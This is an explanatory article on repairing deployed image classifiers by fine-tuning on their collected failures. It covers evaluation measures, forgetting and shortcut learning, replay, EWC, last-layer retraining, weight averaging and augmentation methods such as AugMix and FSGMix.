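# Repairing deployed image classifiers by fine-tuning on collected failures

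## What it means to repair a deployed image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" and "ship", or "nodule" and "no nodule" in a hospital. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn pixel values into one probability per class through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that chain, often millions of them, are called weights. To train a network, developers run labelled pictures through it and compute a loss, a number that grows as the probability on the correct label shrinks. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, they freeze the weights and put the network to use.

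A deployed image classifier makes mistakes. Some are expected, since a classifier that is right on 95% of its test pictures is wrong on the other 5%. Others come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or fog settles in front of a road camera. Repair means changing the network so that it stops making the mistakes that have been found. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network, starting from its present weights. Fine-tuning normally takes much less computation than training from scratch. *Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for evaluating models, includes interviews with 18 machine-learning practitioners, all of whom update their models as they gather data and discover failures in the field. It also reports that an update can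 improve overall performance and still introduce new failures.

### How operators find and label failures

Counting a deployed classifier's mistakes requires correct labels, which do not arrive with the images. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore distinguishes detecting a change in the incoming data, which in the simplest case requires only the inputs, from detecting a fall in accuracy, which requires true labels that are often late, expensive or unobtainable. Detecting a change in the data is a poor substitute for detecting a fall in accuracy because many shifts do no harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, try to address this with an alarm based on disagreement between predictive models, designed not to go off when a shift is harmless. But such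 an alarm indicates only that something is wrong, and repairing the classifier requires specific images with correct labels.

In practice, people collect the failures, mostly by hand. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. The most common method was to compare the software's output on old cases with the written radiology reports. Some departments also relied on users to flag discrepant cases, but busy users often failed to do so. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 imaging algorithms in clinical use at the Mayo Clinic, most of which outline organs or process images rather than classify them. Staff file an error ticket when an output looks wrong, and for three of the algorithms the team keeps the human-corrected outlines as data for future models.

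When there are too many pictures to check them all, operators have to choose which ones people review. The system in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) sends camera-trap pictures to a human annotator when the network's confidence is low. It accepts high-confidence predictions unchecked, and uses both these and the human labels in the next round of training. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) is part of the work on test input prioritisation, which ranks unlabelled inputs by how likely the network is to have misclassified them, so that annotators can label the likeliest mistakes first. Both approaches save a great deal of labour, but they also skew the collection, because a mistake the network makes with full confidence may never reach a human. In the wildlife system, that mistake would go back into training as if it were correct.

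Labels can be wrong too, and collecting failures makes this worse because a correct prediction counts as a failure when the stored label is wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, audited 100 apparent failures of a model that answers questions about images and found that more than a third had wrong labels. That share can be much lower. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software's findings differed from the radiology report on 546 of 650 scans, and the specialist who reviewed the disagreements sided with the report in all but two. The results probably differ because Qi and Wang generated their labels automatically from existing annotations, while a radiologist had written each report about that specific scan.

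### Two aims and four bodies of data

In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) say that a model repaired using a set of failures from deployment should do better on those failures and on similar future cases, and about as well as before on everything else. They compare this to medical treatment, which should cure the complaint and leave the healthy parts alone.

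The words "similar future cases" carry most of the difficulty. Getting the collected failures right is easy, since a large enough network can simply memorise them. An operator wants the failure pattern to go away, meaning the shared condition, such as fog or an unusual background, under which the network tends to fail. To find out whether it has gone, one needs failures that the repair never touched. So a repair experiment involves four bodies of data:

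- The **training set** is what the original network learned from. The repair may use it again.
- The **repair set** holds the labelled examples, mostly or wholly observed failures, that the repair is allowed to learn from.
- The **held-out failures** are inputs that the original network also got wrong, kept out of the repair and used only to test it.
- The **ordinary test set** contains pictures drawn without regard to whether the original network failed on them. It shows whether the repair broke anything.

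Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRepair*, put the problem into a formula. With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

minimise over θ the average of J(f_θ(x), y), for (x, y) drawn from T(D_train, D_repair)

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ(x) for the network's output on picture x, y for the correct label and J for the loss. D_train and D_repair are the training set and the repair set. The important part is T, the rule for making training examples from the two sets. If T returns only the repair set, the formula describes plain fine-tuning on the failures, which Yu and colleagues expect to produce an overfitted network that does badly on the ordinary test set. If T ignores the repair set, training uses no information about the failures. DeepRepair's T gives ordinary training pictures the look of the collected failures.

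The optimiser lowers the loss on the data T provides. The formula includes neither the held-out failures nor the ordinary test set, so it doesn't directly measure either aim. The hope is that T's data is close enough to future failures and to the old data for a lower loss to achieve both aims, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### CIFAR-10-C, the usual stand-in for real conditions

Real failures are slow to collect, so most experiments use artificial ones. These experiments usually start with CIFAR-10, a dataset that Krizhevsky assembled with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and only 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes.

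Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that damage pictures in 15 ways. There are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five levels of severity, from barely visible to severe. They built the main benchmark on ImageNet and also released CIFAR-10-C, a version built on the much smaller CIFAR-10. Applying a corruption to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures at all five levels gives 50,000 damaged pictures per corruption.

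Yu and colleagues trained a network called AllConvNet that correctly classified about 93% of clean test pictures, but only about 80% under JPEG compression and about 43% under Gaussian noise. For each corruption, they ran the original network on all 50,000 pictures and collected the ones it got wrong. They drew 1,000 of these at random as the repair set and held out the rest. For AllConvNet, this left 27,218 failures held out for Gaussian noise and 3,614 for the brightness corruption.

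This setup avoids several problems that operators face. The images need no new labeling, and their labels are as reliable as CIFAR-10's own, because adding fog to a picture of a frog doesn't change the correct label. There are thousands of failures, and every failure in a set shares one known cause, whereas a clinic's error tickets have a mix of causes.

Leakage is also possible because the random draw was over damaged copies. The same photograph can be in the repair set at one severity and among the held-out failures at another, and its clean original is in the ordinary test set. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which compares 16 repair methods, cites DeepRepair among the works whose use of test data may have caused leakage or overfitting. The study instead uses separate training, validation, repair and test data. Qi and Wang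 were stricter and made sure that no image appears on both sides of the split.

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant their corruptions for testing only. They discourage training on them because a network fitted to these corruptions will look more robust than it is, and they supply four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. Repair experiments deliberately go against this advice, since their purpose is to learn from samples of the corruption. That is reasonable as long as nobody reads the result as general robustness, because a good score on held-out fog images after a repair on fog is evidence only about fog.

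### Measuring a repair

Clean accuracy is the share of the uncorrupted test set that a network classifies correctly. Comparing it before and after the repair gives the net effect on normal images. That net effect can be small even when the repair corrects many predictions and spoils many others, so two further measures are used to show these changes.

The repair rate is the share of the original network's test-set failures that the repaired network gets right. You and colleagues print a formula that divides by all test inputs, but they report a repair rate of 27.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original network was wrong on only 2.1% of inputs, so the 27.3% makes sense only as a share of the failures.

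A regression is an input that the original network got right and the repaired one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these negative flips and define the negative flip rate as the fraction of all test inputs that are negative flips. In their motivating example, the owner of a photo collection notices that new software makes mistakes the old software did not, even though accuracy may have improved on average.

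A simple identity ties these measures together. Take a test set of N inputs on which the original network has error rate E, so that it gets E × N of them wrong. A repair with repair rate R turns E × R × N of those into correct answers. If the negative flip rate is F, the repair also turns F × N correct answers into wrong ones. No other change affects the count of correct answers. Dividing by N gives:

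change in accuracy = original error rate × repair rate − negative flip rate

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on a test set of 10,000 pictures, so it gets 500 wrong. A repair with a 40% repair rate and a 2% negative flip rate corrects 200 of those errors but introduces 200 new ones, leaving accuracy at 95%. The two rates cancel out despite their different sizes because the repair rate is a share of the 500 errors, while the negative flip rate is a share of all 10,000 pictures.

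The same repair rate can therefore add very different amounts of accuracy on different test sets. On Gaussian noise, where AllConvNet was wrong more than half the time, a 40% repair rate would add over 22 points of accuracy before regressions. On a classifier that is already 99% accurate, even a perfect repair rate adds one point at most, and a negative flip rate of 1% cancels that gain. One has to apply the identity to each test set separately, with all its terms measured on the same inputs, because a network can become more accurate on foggy images while becoming less accurate on clear ones.

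Some of the repair rate is also churn. Yan and colleagues describe two copies of one network architecture trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation pictures. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%. It also corrects 5.2 of the 21.7 percentage points of error, a repair rate of about 24% without any attempt at repair. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so it should change fewer predictions than a fresh training run, but a repair rate in the twenties reported without a negative flip rate is weak evidence of improvement.

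Reducing churn can also reduce the repair rate. In another of their ImageNet experiments, Yan and colleagues retrained a smaller network and measured a negative flip rate of 6.44%, with the error rate almost unchanged at about 30%. They then added a penalty for departing from the old network's outputs, weighted towards pictures the old network had got right. The negative flip rate fell to 2.35%, but the repair rate implied by the identity also fell, from about 21% to about 7%. The penalty mostly kept the new network close to the old one, including on pictures the old one had got wrong.

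### Why the original network scores zero on held-out failures

Yu and colleagues report that their original networks have an accuracy of 0 on the held-out failures for all 15 corruptions and all three architectures. The accuracy is 0 because the experimenters selected only pictures that the original network got wrong, so it isn't a finding about the networks. On this set, the repaired network's accuracy equals the repair rate and can't be lower than the original network's.

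The original network scores 0% on the held-out failures, so even a repair that ruins it can look like progress. A network left guessing uniformly among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would get about 10% of the held-out failures right, however the experimenter picked the pictures. It would also score about 10% on the ordinary test set, down from 95% in the example above, which would make the damage obvious. A network that always answered "frog" could do better than 10% on the held-out failures if frogs were common among them. Scores near 10% on ten-class held-out failures are therefore no evidence that a repair has worked. The same set also cannot reveal regressions, because it contains nothing that the original network got right.

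The original model is certain to score zero on its collected failures only if the test is repeated exactly. Qi and Wang selected failures with one wording of the instructions to the model and evaluated with a slightly different one. The unmodified model got 10.0% of the held-out failures right under the new wording, compared with none under the old. Many of these recovered answers had been near misses at selection, so a small change was enough to make them correct. An image classifier takes no instructions, but a change in how the images are resized or compressed between selection and testing could plausibly have the same effect. In that case, the right baseline is the original network's score under the final test conditions.

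## Fine-tuning directly on the failures, and why it overfits

The most obvious repair is to fine-tune the deployed network on the pictures it got wrong, one small batch at a time. The engineer still has to choose which weights to update, how fast to change them, how long to train, and whether to include any original training pictures in the batches.

By default, fine-tuning can change every weight, but some methods freeze part of the network. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tune CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They freeze the final layer, which encodes those names.

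The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and a low rate keeps the network closer to its old solution. Ilharco and colleagues use a peak rate of 0.00001 and take 2,000 steps of 128 pictures each. With a repair set of 1,000 failures, that schedule would use each picture 256 times.

Operators can stop fine-tuning after a fixed number of steps, once the network classifies the whole repair set correctly, or when it performs best on separate validation images. Using validation images seems safest, but it uses up labelled failures that could have gone into the repair set or the final test. The simplest version of the method trains on the failures alone, without the old training images.

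### A worked example with three weights

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using two numbers. Shape is positive for a cat-like outline and negative for a dog-like one. Haze is 1 in a hazy picture and 0 in a clear one. The classifier computes

score = w1 × shape + w2 × haze + b

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. Its training pictures were all clear, so w2 is still 0, while w1 = 1 and b = −0.3, a slight lean towards "dog".

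Haze weakens outlines, so a hazy cat has a shape value of only 0.2. The lean outweighs this, giving a score of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the classifier calls the cat a dog. It classifies hazy dogs (shape −0.2), clear cats (shape 1) and clear dogs (shape −1) correctly. Hazy cats are therefore the only failures, so both the repair set and the held-out failures consist entirely of them.

With the standard logistic loss, each training step on a hazy cat adds a small multiple of its features, (0.2, 1), to the two weights, and the same multiple to b. The multiple is the learning rate times 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to "cat". If t is the sum of these multiples so far, then w1 = 1 + 0.2t, w2 = t and b = −0.3 + t, which gives these scores:

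| Picture | Shape, haze | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy cat | 0.2, 1 | −0.1 + 2.04t | comes right at t ≈ 0.05 |
| Hazy dog | −0.2, 1 | −0.5 + 1.96t | goes wrong at t ≈ 0.26 |
| Clear cat | 1, 0 | 0.7 + 1.2t | stays right |
| Clear dog | −1, 0 | −1.3 + 0.8t | goes wrong at t ≈ 1.6 |

The weight on haze grows five times as fast as the weight on shape, because the haze feature is strong and the shape feature is weak in an image of a hazy cat. The classifier learns to treat haze as a sign of a cat.

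Between t = 0.05 and t = 0.26, the classifier gets everything right, but the repair set doesn't show where this range ends. At t = 0.26, the classifier gives hazy cats only a 60% probability of being cats, so more training still lowers the loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, it starts classifying hazy cats correctly on the first step and misclassifying hazy dogs on the sixth. After about 130 steps, it misclassifies clear dogs too, and from then on it calls every picture a cat. At a learning rate of 0.5, the first step both corrects the hazy cats and causes the classifier to misclassify the hazy dogs.

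The classifier gets every held-out failure right from t = 0.05 onwards, even once it answers "cat" for every picture. Its accuracy on clear pictures stays at 100% until t = 1.6. An operator who checked only those two numbers would miss the new errors on hazy dogs. Finding those errors requires testing on hazy pictures that the original classifier got right.

An operator who collects only failures throws away the hazy pictures of dogs that the classifier got right. If half of all hazy pictures show dogs, haze doesn't indicate the class. But every hazy picture in the repair set shows a cat, so selecting only failures has created a misleading link between haze and cats.

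### Memorising, shortcuts and forgetting

The classifier gets the hazy dogs wrong because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that the failures share but that doesn't determine the class. It gets the clear dogs wrong because of forgetting, in which training on new pictures overwrites an ability that those pictures didn't exercise. Plain fine-tuning can also lead the classifier to memorise, or learn to recognise individual pictures. That can't happen in the example so far, since all hazy cats have the same features.

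The model can memorise individual photographs if each one has its own speck of dust, with a feature value of 3 and a weight that no other photograph uses. If the repair set is a single hazy cat, its score rises by 11.04t, of which 9t comes from the speck, while the scores of other hazy cats rise by only 2.04t. The trained photograph is classified correctly at t ≈ 0.009, when all the others are still wrong, so an operator who stops as soon as the repair set is correct has repaired only that photograph. With 100 photographs in the repair set, each speck adds only 0.09t, and new hazy cats are classified correctly almost as soon as the trained ones. More failures therefore reduce memorisation, but they don't remove the shortcut, because training on 100 hazy cats raises the weight on haze just as training on one does.

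Real networks have ample capacity to learn such private features. In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) used plain fine-tuning on 1,000 CIFAR-10 failures as a baseline. The fine-tuned network classified only 13.7% of the held-out failures correctly, or 15.4% with the training set mixed in, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

Memorising is the easiest of these faults to detect, because the network does well on the repair set and badly on held-out failures. Forgetting lowers accuracy on the ordinary test set. Learning a shortcut is overfitting to the repair set, as memorising is, but it can go undetected by both tests. The shortcut also works on the held-out failures, and it has little effect on ordinary test accuracy if pictures taken under the failure condition are rare in ordinary use.

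Forgetting can be severe. *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors* (Yue, 2023) fine-tuned seven detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as naming them, on failures from each of the 15 standard corruptions. One detector lost 41% of its score on clean pictures after training only on zoom-blur failures. For another detector under Gaussian noise, the score on noisy pictures levelled off after some passes through the data while the score on clean pictures kept falling, so further training only made the detector worse.

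### Mixing in old pictures

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training images into the batches along with the failures. The loss then includes the old images, so it penalizes updates that make the classifier worse on them.

Yue compared training on failures alone with training on a mixture of failures and clean versions of pictures. Across the 105 combinations of detector and corruption, training on failures alone gave no statistically clear improvement in seven cases, and training on the mixture gave none in two. The mixture slowed forgetting but didn't stop it. On defocus blur, for example, it raised one detector's precision score on failures from 18.0 to 20.0 but lowered its score on clean pictures from 40.0 to 38.8. Training on failures alone can raise the failure score further, so an operator who looks only at that score would choose the worse repair.

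In the cat and dog example, the choice of old pictures to mix in matters a great deal. Clear cats and clear dogs keep the clear dogs right, but they have no haze and so don't affect w2. The hazy cats still push w2 up, and the classifier still gets hazy dogs wrong. Adding hazy dogs to the mix counters the hazy cats' upward push on w2 and b, while both kinds of picture push w1 up. The classifier then relies more on shape, which is the right repair. An operator should therefore keep some pictures that the network got right under the failure condition, even though they look useless for the repair.

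A CIFAR-10 experiment in *Stable but Wrong* (2026) supports this. It starts with a network that relies on a small patch in the picture as a shortcut. Adding the patch to pictures of anything other than automobiles changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, against 1.2% for a network trained without the shortcut. Updating the network with counterexamples to the shortcut lowered that share to about 10% and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. The shortcut became much weaker but didn't disappear. The experimenters had planted it themselves, so they knew which counterexamples to look for, but an operator with a mix of failures often won't know this.

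Replay can also be hard to do properly. Ilharco and colleagues tried to continue CLIP's original training alongside the new task. The original training used batches of about 32,000 pictures, but their one machine could handle about a thousand at most. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 object classes, fell even when they gave the new task no weight. They suspect the smaller batches alone caused the drop. Replay worked well with a weaker model that they had trained in small batches from the start.

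### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, protect old abilities without replaying old pictures. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities on the old data respond to a small change in weight i. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that matter more to the old task. Tanno and colleagues write the same penalty for a set of failures, with the number of training examples in place of λ, but they use it to trace harmful training data.

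Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a small network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels in its own fixed way. Ordinary training on a new shuffle sharply reduced performance on the old one. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the old performance but kept the network from learning the new task properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes more heavily for weights that matter more to the old task, the network did well on both.

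The results on larger vision models are more mixed. Ilharco and colleagues tried EWC on an open reproduction of CLIP, with values of λ from 0.001 to a million. It balanced new and old accuracy slightly better than weight averaging did on handwritten digits and satellite pictures, but worse on a large set of scenes. Calculating F requires the original training data, so an operator who has only the weights can't use EWC. For the same reason, Ilharco and colleagues couldn't use it on the official CLIP models, whose training data is private.

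EWC also does little to prevent shortcuts, as the cat and dog example shows. For a classifier of that kind, Fᵢ is the average of p(1 − p) times the squared value of feature i. The original pictures had no haze, so F is zero for w2, the weight that carries the shortcut, and the penalty doesn't restrain it. If λ is large enough to hold w1 and b in place, the clear dogs stay correctly classified. But w2 can still grow to 0.1, where the classifier gets the hazy cats right, and then past 0.5, where it gets the hazy dogs wrong. Any weight that the old data didn't use is equally free to move, and a new failure condition is likely to involve some of those weights.

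### Retraining only the last layer

Most of a classifier's layers turn the picture into a list of features, and the last layer weights those features to produce a score for each class. Retraining only the last layer is fast and leaves the features unchanged. This approach works if the network already has the features required but weights them badly.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give evidence that this is often so. They used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. They trained a network on a version with no such mismatches. Its accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 38.4% on the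 normal test pictures, but 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

They then took a network trained on the standard data and replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of images from all four combinations. Accuracy in the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare, the task was to recognise blond hair, and accuracy in the worst combination rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, because the average gives most weight to the common combinations, where the shortcut had helped.

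Retraining the last layer seems to help mostly because the retraining set is balanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of rare to common combinations from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training set and the retraining set. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training on all the data only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set.

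This is a problem for an operator who retrains the last layer on failures alone. If a network judges birds by their background, its failures are mostly waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In a repair set made of those failures, the background again predicts the class almost perfectly, but in reverse, so the new last layer could learn that water means a landbird. The cat and dog classifier is also a single layer on top of two fixed features, and freezing those features didn't prevent errors on hazy dogs.

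A gentler option is to keep all the pictures and give the failures more weight. Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods Hill and colleagues examine, weights each picture by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class and γ sets how strongly the weighting favours mistakes. They attribute the method's success to the better balance this produces. It requires no background labels, and the pictures the network got right still influence the training.

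The method helps less under harder conditions. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on realistic medical data it can raise accuracy in the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared it with four other corrections on small datasets. Most of these datasets had eight training pictures and two validation pictures of the rare combination. A network can memorise eight pictures and still fail on new ones. Accuracy on two validation pictures can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and Delzer and Bender found that it gave no reliable basis for choosing between models or settings. The most consistent method in their comparison generates altered copies of the training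 pictures to break the link between shortcut and class.

### Averaging old and new weights

Ilharco and colleagues let the fine-tuning run its course and then go part of the way back. They set each weight to a mixture of its old and new values:

θ_patched = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

Setting α = 0 gives the original network, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The method tests values in between and keeps the one with the best average accuracy on validation pictures from the new task and an old one. A network halfway between two good ones often works when one was trained starting from the other, though this isn't obvious, since networks aren't linear.

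On nine tasks where CLIP did poorly, such as reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs, the method raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points while lowering ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. It also worked on classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet reached over 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, and their ImageNet accuracy again fell by less than a point. The method did less well on smaller models and on ResNets, a family of convolutional networks that is still common in deployed systems.

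Most of these experiments taught the model an entire task from a full training set, which is easier than repairing a failure pattern from a few hundred mistakes. One experiment came closer to a repair by addressing CLIP's tendency to misread labeled objects, such as mistaking a cat for a dog when the cat has a note reading "dog" stuck on it. Researchers printed wrong class names on scene photographs, fine-tuned on those and averaged the weights. Accuracy on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes rose by 41 percentage points. The training pictures covered many classes and all had text on them, so the presence of text gave no clue to the class. A set of collected failures might well lack that variety.

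In the cat and dog example, averaging has exactly the same effect as stopping earlier, because mixing the weights with proportion α turns t into αt. Suppose the operator trains to t = 2, where the classifier gets every dog wrong. Any α between about 0.03 and 0.12 gives a perfect classifier. But an operator who chooses α by checking hazy cats and clear pictures will see perfect scores up to 0.81, and in most of that range the classifier gets hazy dogs wrong. Real networks behave in a broadly similar way. Ilharco and colleagues found that averaging reproduces the trade-offs from stopping early, lowering the learning rate or penalising movement away from the old weights. Averaging is more convenient, because a single training run yields the whole range of compromises.

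Averaging also helps when a model is repaired several times in a row. After a small CLIP model was fine-tuned on the nine tasks in turn, its combined accuracy on new and old tasks was 4.6 points below the original model's. With averaging after each task, it was 11 points above the original's.

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) compares several of these defences by the average accuracy of two networks after they had learned a dataset as a series of tasks. The datasets include CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renderings of ImageNet objects.

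| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer, ImageNet-R | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.3% | 23.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Replay | 45.8% | 42.9% | 18.3% | 23.8% |
| Replay and averaged model copies | 80.4% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 40.1% |
| Frozen feature layers | 81.5% | 64.2% | 46.8% | 40.6% |

Learning a series of tasks is a harsher test of forgetting than a single repair, and it doesn't test for shortcuts. Every defence still beats plain fine-tuning by a wide margin, though replay alone is the weakest. Freezing the feature layers does about as well as anything else in the table, but it limits what the network can learn. In a separate run on ImageNet-R, a vision transformer whose feature layers stopped learning after the first task finished at 53%. It reached 64% with the same kind of final layer and a method that kept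 the other layers learning while protecting old abilities.

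## Experiments that imitate the collected failures in new training images

Freezing layers, penalising movement and averaging weights limit how far a repair can move the network, but they don't supply the hazy dog pictures that the cat and dog classifier needed. An operator without such pictures could make some by altering clear training pictures, which already have labels, to look like the failures. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training pictures to the training data. If haze covers cats and dogs alike, it no longer predicts the class.

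Two methods from 2020, FSGMix and DeepRepair, use the collected failures to decide how to alter the training images. Both are based heavily on AugMix, which alters training images at random and needs no failures. That makes AugMix the natural baseline, since collecting failures is only worthwhile if it repairs the classifier better than random alteration does.

### AugMix and its consistency loss

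*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) aims to make networks withstand unforeseen corruptions. For each training picture, the method builds three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing the number of colour levels. It blends the three results in random proportions, then blends that mixture with the original picture, again in a random proportion. A long chain can ruin a picture, but blending keeps it recognisable while still producing a lot of variety.

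The method makes two such versions of every picture and trains the network with this loss:

L(p_orig, y) + λ JS(p_orig; p_aug1; p_aug2)

The first term is the usual classification loss on the original picture, where p_orig is the network's list of class probabilities and y is the correct label. The second term is the consistency loss. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the network's answers to the three versions disagree. To compute it, one averages the three lists of probabilities into a list M, then averages the distances from each list to M:

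JS = ⅓ (KL[p_orig ‖ M] + KL[p_aug1 ‖ M] + KL[p_aug2 ‖ M])

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on all three versions, the consistency loss is zero. If the probability drops to 0.3 on one altered version, M is 0.7 for "cat" and the loss rises to about 0.19. The factor λ sets the weight of this loss. The altered pictures enter the total loss only through this term, so they train the network to keep its answer steady when the picture's surface changes.

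Hendrycks and colleagues removed from AugMix every operation that overlaps with the 15 standard corruptions, including changes of contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. AugMix still cut average error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.8% to 15.0% for AllConvNet and from 26.9% to 11.2% for WideResNet, a more modern design. Error on clean images changed little, from 6.1% to 6.5% for AllConvNet and from 5.2% to 4.9% for WideResNet. Random chains of operations alone reduced WideResNet's error on corrupted images to 17.0%, blending several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%.

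Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that random rotations and colour changes can protect a network against blur because some of the altered pictures happen to look like the test corruptions. For example, blending several shifted copies of a picture closely resembles motion blur. They trained WideResNets on 512 combinations of nine operations and used a network's internal features to measure the distance between each corruption and each combination's nearest samples. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance and the error rate had a rank correlation above 0.6. Well-known augmentation methods did much worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike the standard ones.

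One of the smaller experiments used a training mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of noise. Error on noisy test images stayed low until that share was almost zero. To repair a known failure pattern, a network apparently needs only occasional training images that closely resemble the failure.

Mintun and colleagues also point out that if the test corruption is known, developers can simply apply it to the training images. An operator with 1,000 foggy failures is nearly in that position, but has only samples of the corruption and no program that produces it. FSGMix and DeepRepair are two ways to approximate that program from the samples.

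### FSGMix learns which operations to apply

Ren and colleagues keep AugMix's blending and its loss, but replace the random proportions with ones learned from the failures. They use three basic operations: autocontrast, which stretches the range of brightness, rotation, and solarising, which inverts the bright pixels. The four ways of combining these bring the total to seven. FSGMix then works as follows:

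1. For each failure x with correct label y, it looks for seven blending weights w₁ to w₇ that minimise J(f_θ(Σᵢ wᵢ Oᵢ(x)), y), where Oᵢ(x) is the picture after operation i and J is the classification loss. The network itself stays fixed during this search. The result is a recipe for altering the picture so that the unrepaired network classifies it correctly, or comes as close as it can.
2. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the recipes from all the failures. This is a probability distribution made of several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and it captures which weights tend to be high or low together.
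3. For each picture it trains on, it draws two recipes from the mixture, makes two altered versions and updates the network with AugMix's loss.

The training images are meant to become more like the failures, but the recipes describe how to make a failure recognisable, and an operation that corrects a fault need not reproduce it. For example, autocontrast can make a washed-out image recognisable, but it makes ordinary training images less washed-out, if it changes them at all. So whether the recipes help has to be tested by experiment.

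For their experiment, Ren and colleagues drew one random set of blending weights and used it to degrade all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. They collected the ones a WideResNet then got wrong, put 1,000 of them in the repair set and held out the rest. They repaired the network in ten separate runs per method, once using the failures alone and once using the failures together with the 50,000 training pictures. The average accuracy on the held-out failures was:

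| Method | Failures only | Failures and training set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| AugMix | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| FSGMix, one fixed recipe | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| FSGMix, each weight drawn independently | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| FSGMix, Gaussian mixture | 26.9% | 27.2% |

Any augmentation beats plain fine-tuning by a wide margin, but the evidence for modelling the augmentation on the failures is weaker. When only the failures are available for fine-tuning, FSGMix with a Gaussian mixture leads AugMix by 4.6 percentage points. The version that draws the weights independently does no better than AugMix. When the training set is also available, the lead shrinks to 0.9 points. FSGMix therefore looks most useful to an operator who has lost access to the training data, though even then the repaired network misclassifies nearly three quarters of the held-out failures.

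The test is also very favourable to both augmentation methods, because the seven operations used to degrade the test pictures are the same seven that FSGMix and AugMix apply during the repair. Hendrycks and colleagues had deliberately avoided this overlap. Real fog and sensor noise differ from blends of rotated and solarised copies.

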